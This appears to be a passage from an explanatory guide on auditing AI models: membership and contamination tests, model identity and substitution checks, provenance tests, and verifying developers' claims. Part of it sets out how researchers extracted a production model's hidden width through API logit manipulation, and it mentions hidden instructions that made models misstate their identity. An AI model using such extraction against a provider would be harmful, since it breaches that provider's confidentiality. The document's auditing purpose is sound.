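Membership inference means testing from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. For a language model, the simplest test uses the probability that the model assigns to each word of a document, given the words before it. If the document consists of the words $x_1,\dots,x_n$, its loss is

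$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model's loss on a document is lower when the model gives the actual next words higher probabilities. If it gives each one a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives each one a probability of one in ten, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training text, so a low loss on a document is a hint that the document was in the training data. The auditor picks a threshold and flags every document whose loss is below it. The true positive rate is the share of members (documents in the training data) that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A higher threshold raises both rates.

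Some text, such as a list of the months, is easy to predict whether or not the developer trained the model on it. Researchers have tried to correct for this in several ways, many of which *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared. One correction divides the model's score by a measure of how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Another compares the document with a copy that contains typos or synonyms, since the model should predict the original wording better only if it trained on it. A third, Min-K% Prob, averages the score over only the least probable words. All of them require grey-box access, because they use the model's word probabilities, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't show.

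Even when a test has a low false positive rate, most of the articles it flags can be false positives. Suppose a publisher gives the auditor 1,000 articles, of which the developer trained on 50. A test that detects 10% of the training articles at a 1% false positive rate flags about 5 of the 50 correctly and 9.5 of the other 950 wrongly, so about two thirds of the flagged articles were not in the training data. If the developer had trained on 500 of the articles, the same test would flag about 50 correctly and 5 wrongly. So the reliability of a flag depends on how many of the articles the developer used, which the auditor is trying to find out.

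The auditor learns even less from the articles that the test doesn't flag. In the first case, 45 of the roughly 985 unflagged articles (4.6%) were in the training data, compared with 5% of all the articles tested.

### Where the false positive rate comes from

To set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the auditor needs documents that were certainly not in the training data, but only the developer knows which documents it left out. The threshold is the loss below which only 1% of these documents fall. They must otherwise resemble the suspect documents. If they are harder to predict for some other reason, the threshold will be too high, and the test will flag more than 1% of the suspect documents that the developer never used.

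Documents written after the developer finished the model can serve as non-members, but they can make a membership test look more accurate than it is. Early research on language models used such documents and seemed to get good results. WikiMIA, a popular test set, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Maini and colleagues found that Min-K% Prob had an AUC (the measure from the sepsis studies) of about 0.7 on this set. When the members and non-members came from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

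They then replaced the older pages with Wikipedia text that the developers had held out of training. The AUC was still 0.7 even though neither group contained any members, so the test was detecting the age of the text.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that the models had contributed little to published membership inference results on eight test sets. They separated members of the training data from non-members without querying any model, and did better than the best published tests that had queried one. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published test detected 43% of the members in WikiMIA, one of the eight sets. A program that only looked for dates in the text detected 52%, and one that counted words detected 95%.

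Choosing non-members from a nearby date doesn't fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues compared scientific articles from February 2023 with articles from March 2023, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-4. The March articles were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from the template of a conference with a deadline that month. *SoK* (2024), a review of these tests, found that a word-counting classifier could separate members from non-members in every released test set where researchers had collected the non-members afterwards.

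An auditor may wrongly accuse a developer if the test's threshold was set with text from a different period than the text in question. Suppose a newspaper suspects that a model was trained on its articles from 2015, and the auditor sets the threshold with articles from this year. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that such a threshold tests for the change over time instead of membership. The test might then flag the 2015 articles even if the developer never used them.

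A developer could hold out a random sample of documents before training and give it to the auditor, which would help without revealing the data the model was trained on. The auditor would still have to trust that the sample was random and that the developer had left it out of training.

### Comparison with other models

Instead of relying on known non-members, the auditor can train comparison models, usually called reference models. In one of the strongest methods, LiRA, the auditor trains many models on different random halves of a large pool of text. With 128 models, each document is in the training data of about 64 and missing from the rest. The auditor records the document's loss in both groups and checks which group the target model's loss fits better. This avoids false alarms on predictable text, such as a list of the months, because its loss is low in both groups.

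Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, a scale that no outside auditor is likely to match. When the target model had gone through its text once, as is common in large training runs, and the amount of text was in a standard proportion to its number of weights, the AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and only 0.553 for the one with a billion. The AUC was 0.753 for a model with 140 million weights that had gone once through about a seventh of the standard amount of text.

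The test worked better when the model had trained on the same text more than once. With a 44-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the amount of text and trained on it twice. With a larger model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. An auditor therefore has a better chance of detecting a document that appears many times in the training data than one that appears once.

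Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Picking 1,000 at random would have given about 500 mistakes, because half of the documents in the pool were members. The share of mistakes would be much higher if only one document in twenty were a member.

A model may be unable to reproduce a text even when a test correctly identifies it as a member of the training set. Hayes and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 230,000 attempts to get the model to write out a passage from even the easiest of the 713 members. In a copyright dispute, a membership test might therefore support the claim that the developer copied a book for training, but not the claim that the model gives copies to its users.

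To use LiRA, the auditor also has to know the target's architecture and training setup, which the developer is withholding, and have a pool of text like the developer's. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well weaker tests can do in the same setting, which is discouraging for an auditor who can't train any reference models. However, their largest model was tiny by current standards, and larger models might memorize more.

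*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, evaluates 18 membership tests on the OLMo 2 family of language models, whose training data are public. The best AUC was 0.68. Results improved between models with 1 billion and 13 billion weights, but not between 13 billion and 32 billion. Curated mathematics data were far easier to detect than other kinds. When the non-members didn't match the members, the AUC of some tests shifted by as much as 0.42, which is enough to make a test that is no better than chance look excellent.

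*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) offers a cleaner way to evaluate membership tests, using a version of a model that its developer saved partway through training. Text that the developer used before that point is a member, and text that it used afterwards is a non-member from the same source. The method works only if the developer has published both the data and the saved versions, so it can show how good a test is on open models but can't calibrate the test for a closed one.

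Auditors have better prospects when a developer has fine-tuned a public model on a small private dataset. The public version can then serve as the reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's probabilities have risen relative to a reference model at the points where the model predicts the wrong word. The average rise was about 0.3 for text in the training data and at most 0.04 for other text, whether the text was easy or hard to predict. An auditor could use such a test on a hospital chatbot if the developer at least disclosed which public model it had started from.

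It isn't always clear what counts as a member. Suppose a developer excluded a newspaper's website but trained on other sites that had copied its articles. The articles may look like members although the developer never took them from the newspaper. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes the reverse problem, that a developer may paraphrase a document before training, so the data contains its sensitive information but not its exact words. An auditor should therefore report that the model probably trained on this text or something very close to it, and leave open where the developer got it.

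### Testing a whole collection

A publisher usually cares whether the developer trained on its catalogue, not on one particular paragraph. Maini and colleagues therefore proposed dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many documents.

Suppose an author suspects that a model was trained on her published books. She supplies passages from them and others that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts. An arbiter with access to the model's probabilities divides both sets in half. On the first halves, the arbiter calculates 52 different membership scores for each passage and fits a linear regression to learn which scores best separate the published passages from the drafts. The arbiter applies this regression to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the average result for the published passages differs from the average for the drafts.

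A small difference per passage can be detected if there are many passages. Suppose the average scores of the published passages and the drafts differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for a single passage would be only about 0.53. With 100 passages in each group, the difference would be 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it would be 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large in the expected direction only about 1% of the time.

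Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. Using 1,000 training passages and 1,000 held-out ones from each of the Pile's 20 parts, the test gave a p-value below 0.1 for every part. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer hadn't used the text. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. When they compared two sets of held-out passages, there were no false alarms.

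These results depend on the two sets coming from the same source in the same way, as they do in the Pile. An author's published books and drafts don't meet this condition, because only the books have been edited. If editing alone shifts the scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same 1,000 passages will produce the same small p-value for a developer that never used the books. Testing more passages makes this false positive more likely, because the test becomes more sensitive to any difference between the sets.

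An author could check for this by running the same test on a model finished before the books came out. That model can't have trained on them, so a positive result would show that the drafts are a poor comparison.

Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, applied a related idea to the hospital's question about withdrawn records. They trained a neural network on 4,000 chest x-rays, then tested whether an auditor could distinguish groups of 800 that were in the training data from groups that weren't. The auditor trains a separate model on other x-rays to learn how such a model responds to images it trained on. This gives thresholds for three scores, including how confident the model is and whether its answer is right. An x-ray counts as memorised if it passes any threshold. The test was correct for every group, even when 40% of the auditor's images were noisy.

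That success came in favourable conditions. The auditor knew the training algorithm, and the network had gone through its images 30 times, which makes membership much easier to detect. The test's default result is also that the model has memorised the x-rays, unless the scores show otherwise. A model that got nearly every new x-ray right could therefore fail the test even though it had never trained on them.

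None of these methods can establish that patients over 85 are missing from the training data. The auditor could test the records of some older patients, but the results would often be negative even if the developer had trained on those records. A negative result also would not show whether the developer had used the records of other patients of the same age.

### Contaminated test sets

When the suspect collection is a published test set, the auditor can use the order of its questions, which is usually fixed in the file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to design a statistical test that compares the file with shuffled copies of itself, so the auditor doesn't need any known non-members.

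The auditor joins the questions into one long text in their published order, gets the probability that the model assigns to it, and does the same for $m$ random shuffles. If $k$ of the shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If the published order is more probable than each of 99 shuffles, $p$ is 1/100, or 0.01. If two shuffles are more probable, $p$ is 0.03. With 99 shuffles, $p$ cannot be below 0.01, so Oren and colleagues also developed a version that splits the file into groups of neighbouring questions. This version compares each group's published order with the average of its shuffles, then combines the differences in a t-test.

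*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* checks its contamination test on a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained for the study on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. For the sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below one in a billion. The test missed all three sets that appeared only once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Detection became reliable at about four copies.

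Oren and colleagues then tested four public models of the time on eight well-known benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on one science test, which they considered borderline because they had run dozens of such comparisons.

A positive result is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. Numbered questions or adjacent duplicates can make that order more probable to any model. The researchers suspected this problem in at least 14 of the files in MMLU, a large exam benchmark. As a check, they ran the test on a model that had trained only on medical papers and so couldn't have trained on the benchmarks. They advise anyone who publishes a test set to shuffle it first and say so.

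A negative result is weak evidence that the model never saw the test questions. The test file may have appeared only once in the training data, the developer may have shuffled or reworded the questions, or the model may have trained on the textbook the examiners took them from. Any of these could inflate the model's score without making it assign a higher probability to the questions' published order.

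Reinforcement learning, a newer form of training, makes contamination even harder to detect. The model writes its own answers to a problem, and the developer's software rewards the correct ones. This doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the problem's text, so the model's loss on that text provides little evidence of contamination. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on mathematics and logic problems in this way and found that existing tests performed only about as well as guessing.

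Tao and colleagues propose a test called Self-Critique. The auditor has the model solve a problem, then shows the model its solution and asks for a different one. For each word of both answers, the auditor measures the entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next word. If the two entropy patterns are very similar, the model may be unable to move away from a solution that earned rewards in training. The test improved the AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods, but they tried it only on models with up to 7 billion weights. They call it a black-box method, but it requires next-word probabilities.

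An auditor who only wants to know whether the 90% exam score is inflated can take the simpler approach of writing new questions of the same kind. If the chatbot gets 70% on those, the published score is a poor guide to its performance, whatever caused the gap. This test requires only the chatbot's answers, but the auditor has to check that the new questions aren't harder, for instance by giving both sets to medical students.

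### Distill-and-Compare

For a risk score, such as a bank's credit score, the auditor may be more interested in which facts about people went into the model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method for auditors who can't query the model. It requires records of people the model has already scored and of what happened to them afterwards.

The auditor trains two models on these records. The mimic model is trained to predict the secret score, and the outcome model is trained to predict the real outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan. Both are transparent models of the same class, which add up one curve for each input and can include terms for pairs of inputs. For the credit score in the first section, each curve in the mimic model would be a straight line, and the one for missed payments would rise by 0.8 per missed payment. The auditor puts the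 score and the outcome on a common scale, then subtracts one model's curves from the other's. If the outcome model's line rises by only 0.4 per missed payment, the secret score penalises missed payments twice as much as the repayment records justify.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores with answers they could check. The first was a simple formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. Given more than 126,000 records and 40 inputs, the mimic model recovered all three point values and gave the other inputs no weight. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 facts about each person and said that the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others,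 which included race and sex.

Tan and colleagues then examined two scores whose form they didn't know. One came from Lending Club, an online loan company that publishes its risk ratings and the results of its loans. In the outcome model, having a mortgage increased the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than in later years. This effect was much smaller in the mimic model. They suggest that the company may have been slow to update its score. If so, an auditor could also infer something about the age of the score's training data.

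The fourth was the COMPAS re-arrest score, where the mimic and outcome models matched on prior offences but differed on race, sex, and the youngest and oldest defendants. The mimic model's typical error was about two points on a ten-point scale, so its curves are less trustworthy than those for the other three. More flexible models did no better, and adding another 3,000 people barely helped, so the records probably lacked some of the information COMPAS uses.

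Tan and colleagues test whether the auditor's records are missing an important input. Suppose a bank's score uses income, which also predicts repayment, but the records don't include it. Both of the auditor's models will then tend to make larger errors for people with unusual incomes. If the two models' errors are positively correlated, the records are probably missing such an input. For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, while for the other three scores it was close to zero.

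The test can miss the inputs that matter most in a discrimination audit. If the bank secretly penalises people from one postcode who repay as reliably as everyone else, the missing postcode will cause errors in the mimic model but not in the outcome model, so the two models' errors may be uncorrelated. The auditor should therefore also check how well the mimic model reproduces the score, since a large unexplained remainder can indicate a hidden input even if the correlation is zero.

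In the table, "probabilities" means those that the model assigns to words or answers.

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test with a single score | Probabilities; known non-members that match the suspect documents | The document is somewhat more likely to have been in the data | Almost nothing |
| Membership test with reference models | Probabilities; the architecture, training setup and similar data | Stronger evidence, but still often wrong for a single document | Little, especially if the document appeared only once |
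| Dataset inference | Probabilities; private documents from the same source | The model probably trained on the collection or close copies, if the two sets match | The test found no difference with this many documents |
| Audit of removed data (*EMA*) | Probabilities; the training algorithm and similar data | The model treats the records like training data | The records don't look memorised, though the developer may have used them |
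| Order test | Probabilities; a test set in an arbitrary published order | The model trained on the test set in that order | Single, shuffled or reworded copies remain possible |
| Self-Critique | Probabilities for the model's own answers | The problem may have been part of reinforcement learning | Little so far, because researchers have tried it only on small models |
| Distill-and-Compare | Records with scores and outcomes; no queries | The score varies with an input, directly or through a stand-in | The score doesn't noticeably vary with that input in these records |
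| Missing-feature test | The same records | The score probably uses an input that predicts the outcome and that the auditor lacks | The score may still use hidden inputs that don't predict the outcome |

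## Inferring the architecture and identity of the model

Membership tests that use reference models work best if those models have the same architecture as the target, so an auditor may want to infer the architecture if the developer won't disclose it. Knowing the architecture can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs if it narrows the target to a small class of models, because the answers to a few queries then determine the answers to many others. It also makes comparisons with other models fairer. If a hospital's chatbot does badly in Spanish while another model of the same type and size does well, size is not the problem, and the auditor has a reason to ask about the training data.

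Each type of model also has known weaknesses to check. With a linear formula like the bank's, the auditor should try extreme applicants, such as the one with forty years of history. A decision tree treats everyone beyond its last cutoff alike, so the auditor should instead compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff. Image networks can misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice.

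### Guessing the design from the answers

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained a classifier to use a network's outputs to predict how the network was built. They assembled about 11,000 networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks differed in 12 attributes, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the amount of training data. The researchers trained the classifier to predict these attributes from the outputs of 5,000 of the networks on the same 100 images, then tested it on 1,000 other networks.

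The classifier correctly identified 73% of the networks' attributes on average when given the probability that each network assigned to every digit, but only 39.5% when given just each network's top answer. Guessing would get 35% right. Accurate digit-recognition networks nearly all give the same top answer, so the probabilities they assign to the other digits reveal much more about how they differ.

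Oh and colleagues also tested 19 public networks that recognise objects in photographs. Their classifier used 100 queries to predict which of five families a network belonged to, and it was right 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Predicting the family made the network slightly easier to fool. Altered images designed for the predicted family fooled it 85.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for images designed for several families at once.

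*DREAM* (2023) points out that the digit method needs a collection of networks trained on the same data as the target, which outsiders can rarely get. Training thousands of large language models for comparison would also be far too expensive.

### How full scores reveal a model's width

An auditor can learn one fact about a language model's architecture, its width, without any comparison models. The last step of a typical language model turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the width is the length of that list.

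Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. From the hidden numbers $a$ and $b$, it calculates the scores $a$, $b$, $a+b$, $2a-b$ and $a+3b$. The auditor sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Scores for the five words |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 4 |
| Second | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 3, 5 |
| Third | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0, 7 |

The third list of scores is three times the first minus the second. Any later list will also be a combination of the first two, because two hidden numbers can vary in only two independent ways. All the lists therefore lie in a two-dimensional plane within the five-dimensional space of possible lists. An auditor can find the width by collecting lists until new ones are only combinations of old ones, then counting the independent lists, of which there are two here.

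In general, the scores are

$$s=Wg$$

where $g$ contains the $d$ hidden numbers and $W$ is a table of weights with one row per word and $d$ columns. However many words there are, the scores can't fill more than $d$ dimensions. Rounding errors blur this in practice, so researchers calculate how much each additional dimension contributes and look for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the drop at 2,048, give or take one, for an open model whose width is 2,048.

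Commercial services didn't show all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the five most likely words and let users raise the scores of words they chose. The researchers pushed four words at a time into the top five, then subtracted the amount they had added to the scores. For a dollar or two per model, they found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for its babbage, which OpenAI confirmed. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it.

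*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports the same discovery, made independently, and estimates gpt-3.5-turbo's width at 4,096. The measurements showed a drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers suspected that corrupted outputs had inflated the count, and chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two. That assumption makes the estimate less certain, since Carlini and colleagues found that another OpenAI model, babbage-002, has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

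OpenAI and Google responded by changing their services to make the method harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues note that hiding the probabilities isn't enough by itself, because a user can still search for the adjustment that makes each word the most likely output. They estimate that this search would raise the cost of mapping the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about $500 to about $16,000. They know of no method that works if users can't adjust the scores at all.

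An auditor can still ask the developer for the full scores on a few thousand prompts, which would also help identify later changes. If the scores change but stay in the same space, the developer has probably changed the hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself changes, the developer has retrained the last layer too. However, the developer can distort the measurement. Carlini and colleagues made a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random extra dimensions.

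### Checking which model gives the answers

An auditor often needs to know only whether the answers come from the model named in the contract, not what its architecture is. Many companies host open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware, and a host can save money by secretly using a smaller or quantized version.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models from other companies a hidden instruction to call themselves Meta's LLaMA, and the models mostly did. Without that instruction, they usually named their model family correctly but couldn't reliably say how large they were or whether they had been quantized.

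An auditor can't identify a model just by comparing its individual answers with those of a downloaded copy, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues compared answers from commercial services with answers from their own copies of the models on 100 questions. They found no exact matches even with the randomness turned off, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

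Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples of answers. The auditor puts the same 20 to 25 prompts to the service and to a copy running on the published weights, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where they have the same word or character. The distance between the samples is

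$$D=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ and $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ are the average matches within each sample and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average match between them. If answers within each sample match in 12 positions on average but answers from different samples match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance.

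In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Nine companies claimed to be serving four of Meta's Llama models there. The answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, which the paper discloses.)

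The test shows that the answers differ but not why. Answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from the original as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Perplexity's answers were also less varied, which less random word sampling could have contributed to.

### Substitutions that escape detection

A quantized copy is much harder to detect than a different model. The text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On smaller models, the two-sample test detected the quantized version in fewer than 20% of trials. Gao and colleagues had reported a median detection rate of 77% for quantization and watermarking, so an auditor should try the test on a known substitute before relying on that figure.

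A host can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. When a quantized model gave 20% of the answers, the test detected it about as often as it would wrongly flag an honest host. This happens because, when a substitute gives a share $\rho$ of the answers, the distance is only $\rho^2$ times its value for full substitution. In the example above, 20% substitution reduces the distance from 6 to 0.24. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes low substitution rates as the economically relevant case, because the host saves money while most answers remain genuine.

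A host that recognises well-known test questions could send only those to the genuine model, so the auditor should write new prompts that look like ordinary customer requests. If the host shows word probabilities, the auditor can compare them with those from the published weights. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, but a host can stop showing the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI showed them for the 20 most likely words and Anthropic didn't show any.

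Text-only tests can also save on paid queries. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the local answers.

All these comparisons with a local copy require published weights. For closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller with the developer's official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed an identity test, and three more gave noticeably different answers. On one set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about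 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

LLMmap tests a model's identity by comparing its answers with those of known models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight queries. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that one match does not show which model will answer later requests.

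### Honest settings and later changes

Many of a host's choices affect the answers without changing the model, such as the temperature (how randomly the model picks words) and any hidden instructions. A test that treats only the auditor's own settings as correct can wrongly flag these choices as a switch to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often one test raised an alarm after different changes.

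| What changed | Share of trials with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% |
| Temperature of zero, so no randomness | 60% |
| Lowest instead of highest reasoning effort | 61% |
| A different model | 78% |

The paper concludes that the test correctly ignores a small change in temperature, and the table supports this. But changing how long a model reasons before answering triggered almost as many alarms as replacing the model, so an auditor should ask the host for its settings before reporting a substitution.

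When a developer serves its own closed model, nobody outside has a trusted copy, so an auditor can only check whether the model still behaves as it did during the audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. At the prices of the time, checking one endpoint hourly for a year would cost $0.14 with word probabilities and $146 with the two-sample test.

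*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap method for detecting changes in a model when the service shows only text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model usually gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and then one of the words stops appearing. To find such prompts, the auditor submits many random ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial models. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as those of earlier text-only methods. A detected change could be in the weights, the hidden instructions or just the hardware.

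### Testing whether one model descends from another

Suppose a company says it trained its hospital chatbot on 50,000 discharge letters. If it started from another developer's model, that statement may be true but leave out almost everything the chatbot learned from. An auditor who identifies this parent model knows whom else to ask about training data. Even if the parent's developer won't disclose its data, the auditor can use what others have found out about the parent. Biases and security flaws in a parent often carry over to models built from it, so the auditor can check for known ones directly.

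*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test based on the observation that a derived model's answers remain unusually similar to its parent's. The test checks whether a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. Choosing the same next word 70% of the time, for example, would be little evidence of derivation if unrelated models also agreed with the parent 70% of the time. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived.

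*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests whether a suspect model descends from a parent model, using prompts designed to make the parent and its descendants prefer one word over another. It reports almost no false alarms with five parents and about 700 suspects, but the test could be less reliable on a service that limits the number of queries. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that requires the parent's scores but only text from the suspect, which suits an auditor with an open-weight parent and a closed suspect. This test assumes that the suspect's owner isn't trying to evade it, so a negative result doesn't rule out a parent that the owner wants to hide.

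*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another test, which the parent model's developer can run using the random order of the parent's training examples. Models tend to memorize later examples better, and a descendant may inherit this pattern, while a model trained independently shouldn't show it. An outside auditor can't run this test when the parent's training data and their order are secret.

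A developer can also mark a model by planting a secret response in it, then look for that response in suspected copies. In *KinGuard*'s (2026) experiments, further training completely erased one older kind of mark, and merging the marked model with another model quickly erased two older kinds. The paper's own marks survived both, but they help only if the original model's developer planted them and agrees to check for them.

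### What a name and a width leave unknown

An auditor who correctly identifies a model's type and width still knows little about what it learned. The two credit formulas in the first section had the same inputs and form but reached opposite decisions on the same applicant. A language model of width 4,096 could have learned from medical journals or from internet forums. The width doesn't determine the model's size either. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, but some designs use only part of their weights for each word and can be much larger.

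Filters, hidden instructions and routing can distort these results, as in any test that uses only outputs. If the host sends easy questions to a smaller model, an identity test that uses easy questions examines only the smaller model. Where a service lets customers choose the host and turn off automatic switching to other hosts, the auditor should do both, as *KBF* (2026) did when recording its reference answers. Ordinary chatbot users usually don't have these options.

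Infrastructure faults can make a model give wrong answers even when nobody has swapped it for another. Chauvin and colleagues recount that such faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who had tested the model before the faults began could no longer have relied on those results.

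## Checking a developer's statements about data and architecture

An auditor still has to check whether a developer's answers are true. Suppose the bank now says that its credit score adds up three weighted inputs, and that it fitted the weights to 200,000 loans from every region of the country, but it won't let the auditor take away a copy of the formula or the records. The table lists five ways to check such statements, starting with the most practical.

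| Route | What the auditor learns | What the auditor has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing documents and interviews | Whether the developer's statements agree with each other | That the documents are genuine | Staff time |
| Inspecting files on the developer's premises | What the files contain | That the developer trained the model on these files | More staff time, security checks, supervision |
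| Sending a program to run on the developer's data | The program's results, such as counts | That the developer ran it unchanged, on the right files | Time to write the program and get it approved |
| Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the program it ran | Which program produced the results | The chip's maker and the physical security of the machine | Suitable chips, little extra computing |
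| Cryptographic proof | That a hidden model or dataset meets an exact condition | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | From seconds to years of computing |

### Documents, interviews and inspection

Some statements are easy to check against each other because they involve numbers. A language model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a 14-gigabyte file. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), so training this model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 58,000 hours. If the developer's bills show a total of 20,000 hours on such chips, at least one of its figures is wrong. If they show 58,000, the figures are consistent, but the auditor still doesn't know which text the developer used.

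Interviews work best when the auditor questions people separately. If an engineer mentions a filter that dropped loans without a postcode, and the documentation omits it, the auditor can ask which regions lost the most records. Agreement between employees is weaker evidence than a discrepancy, since they may have taken their answers from the same brochure.

On the bank's premises, the auditor can compare the training file with the original loan agreements, and should check in both directions. Tracing 300 random records from the file back to their agreements tests whether the records are real. If all 300 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the file's records are false. Looking in the file for 300 random loans from the bank's ledger tests whether the bank left any out.

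*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how developers can limit the risk of letting outsiders see their files. The May 2026 report is by a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce had Google's support and consulted 39 experts. It rated how much each kind of access to a closed, advanced model could help an attacker. Access to training data was rated high for the danger that someone learns enough to build a similar model, and for the danger that sensitive records leak by accident. Permission to read the weights was rated high for theft and accidental exposure. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

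Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative, and they rest partly on expert judgement. The recommended controls are mostly familiar from other kinds of security work:

- computers from which nobody can export files, and isolated hardware for access to weights
- access to only what the particular audit needs
- security screening of the auditor's staff, and logs of every session
- accounts that expire automatically, so that nobody can use them after the audit
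- contracts that require the auditor to destroy data and report any breach

For the bank, this could mean a two-week account on a computer in its office, with names removed from the records. The taskforce found no shared international standard for such access, so auditors and developers have to negotiate the terms each time.

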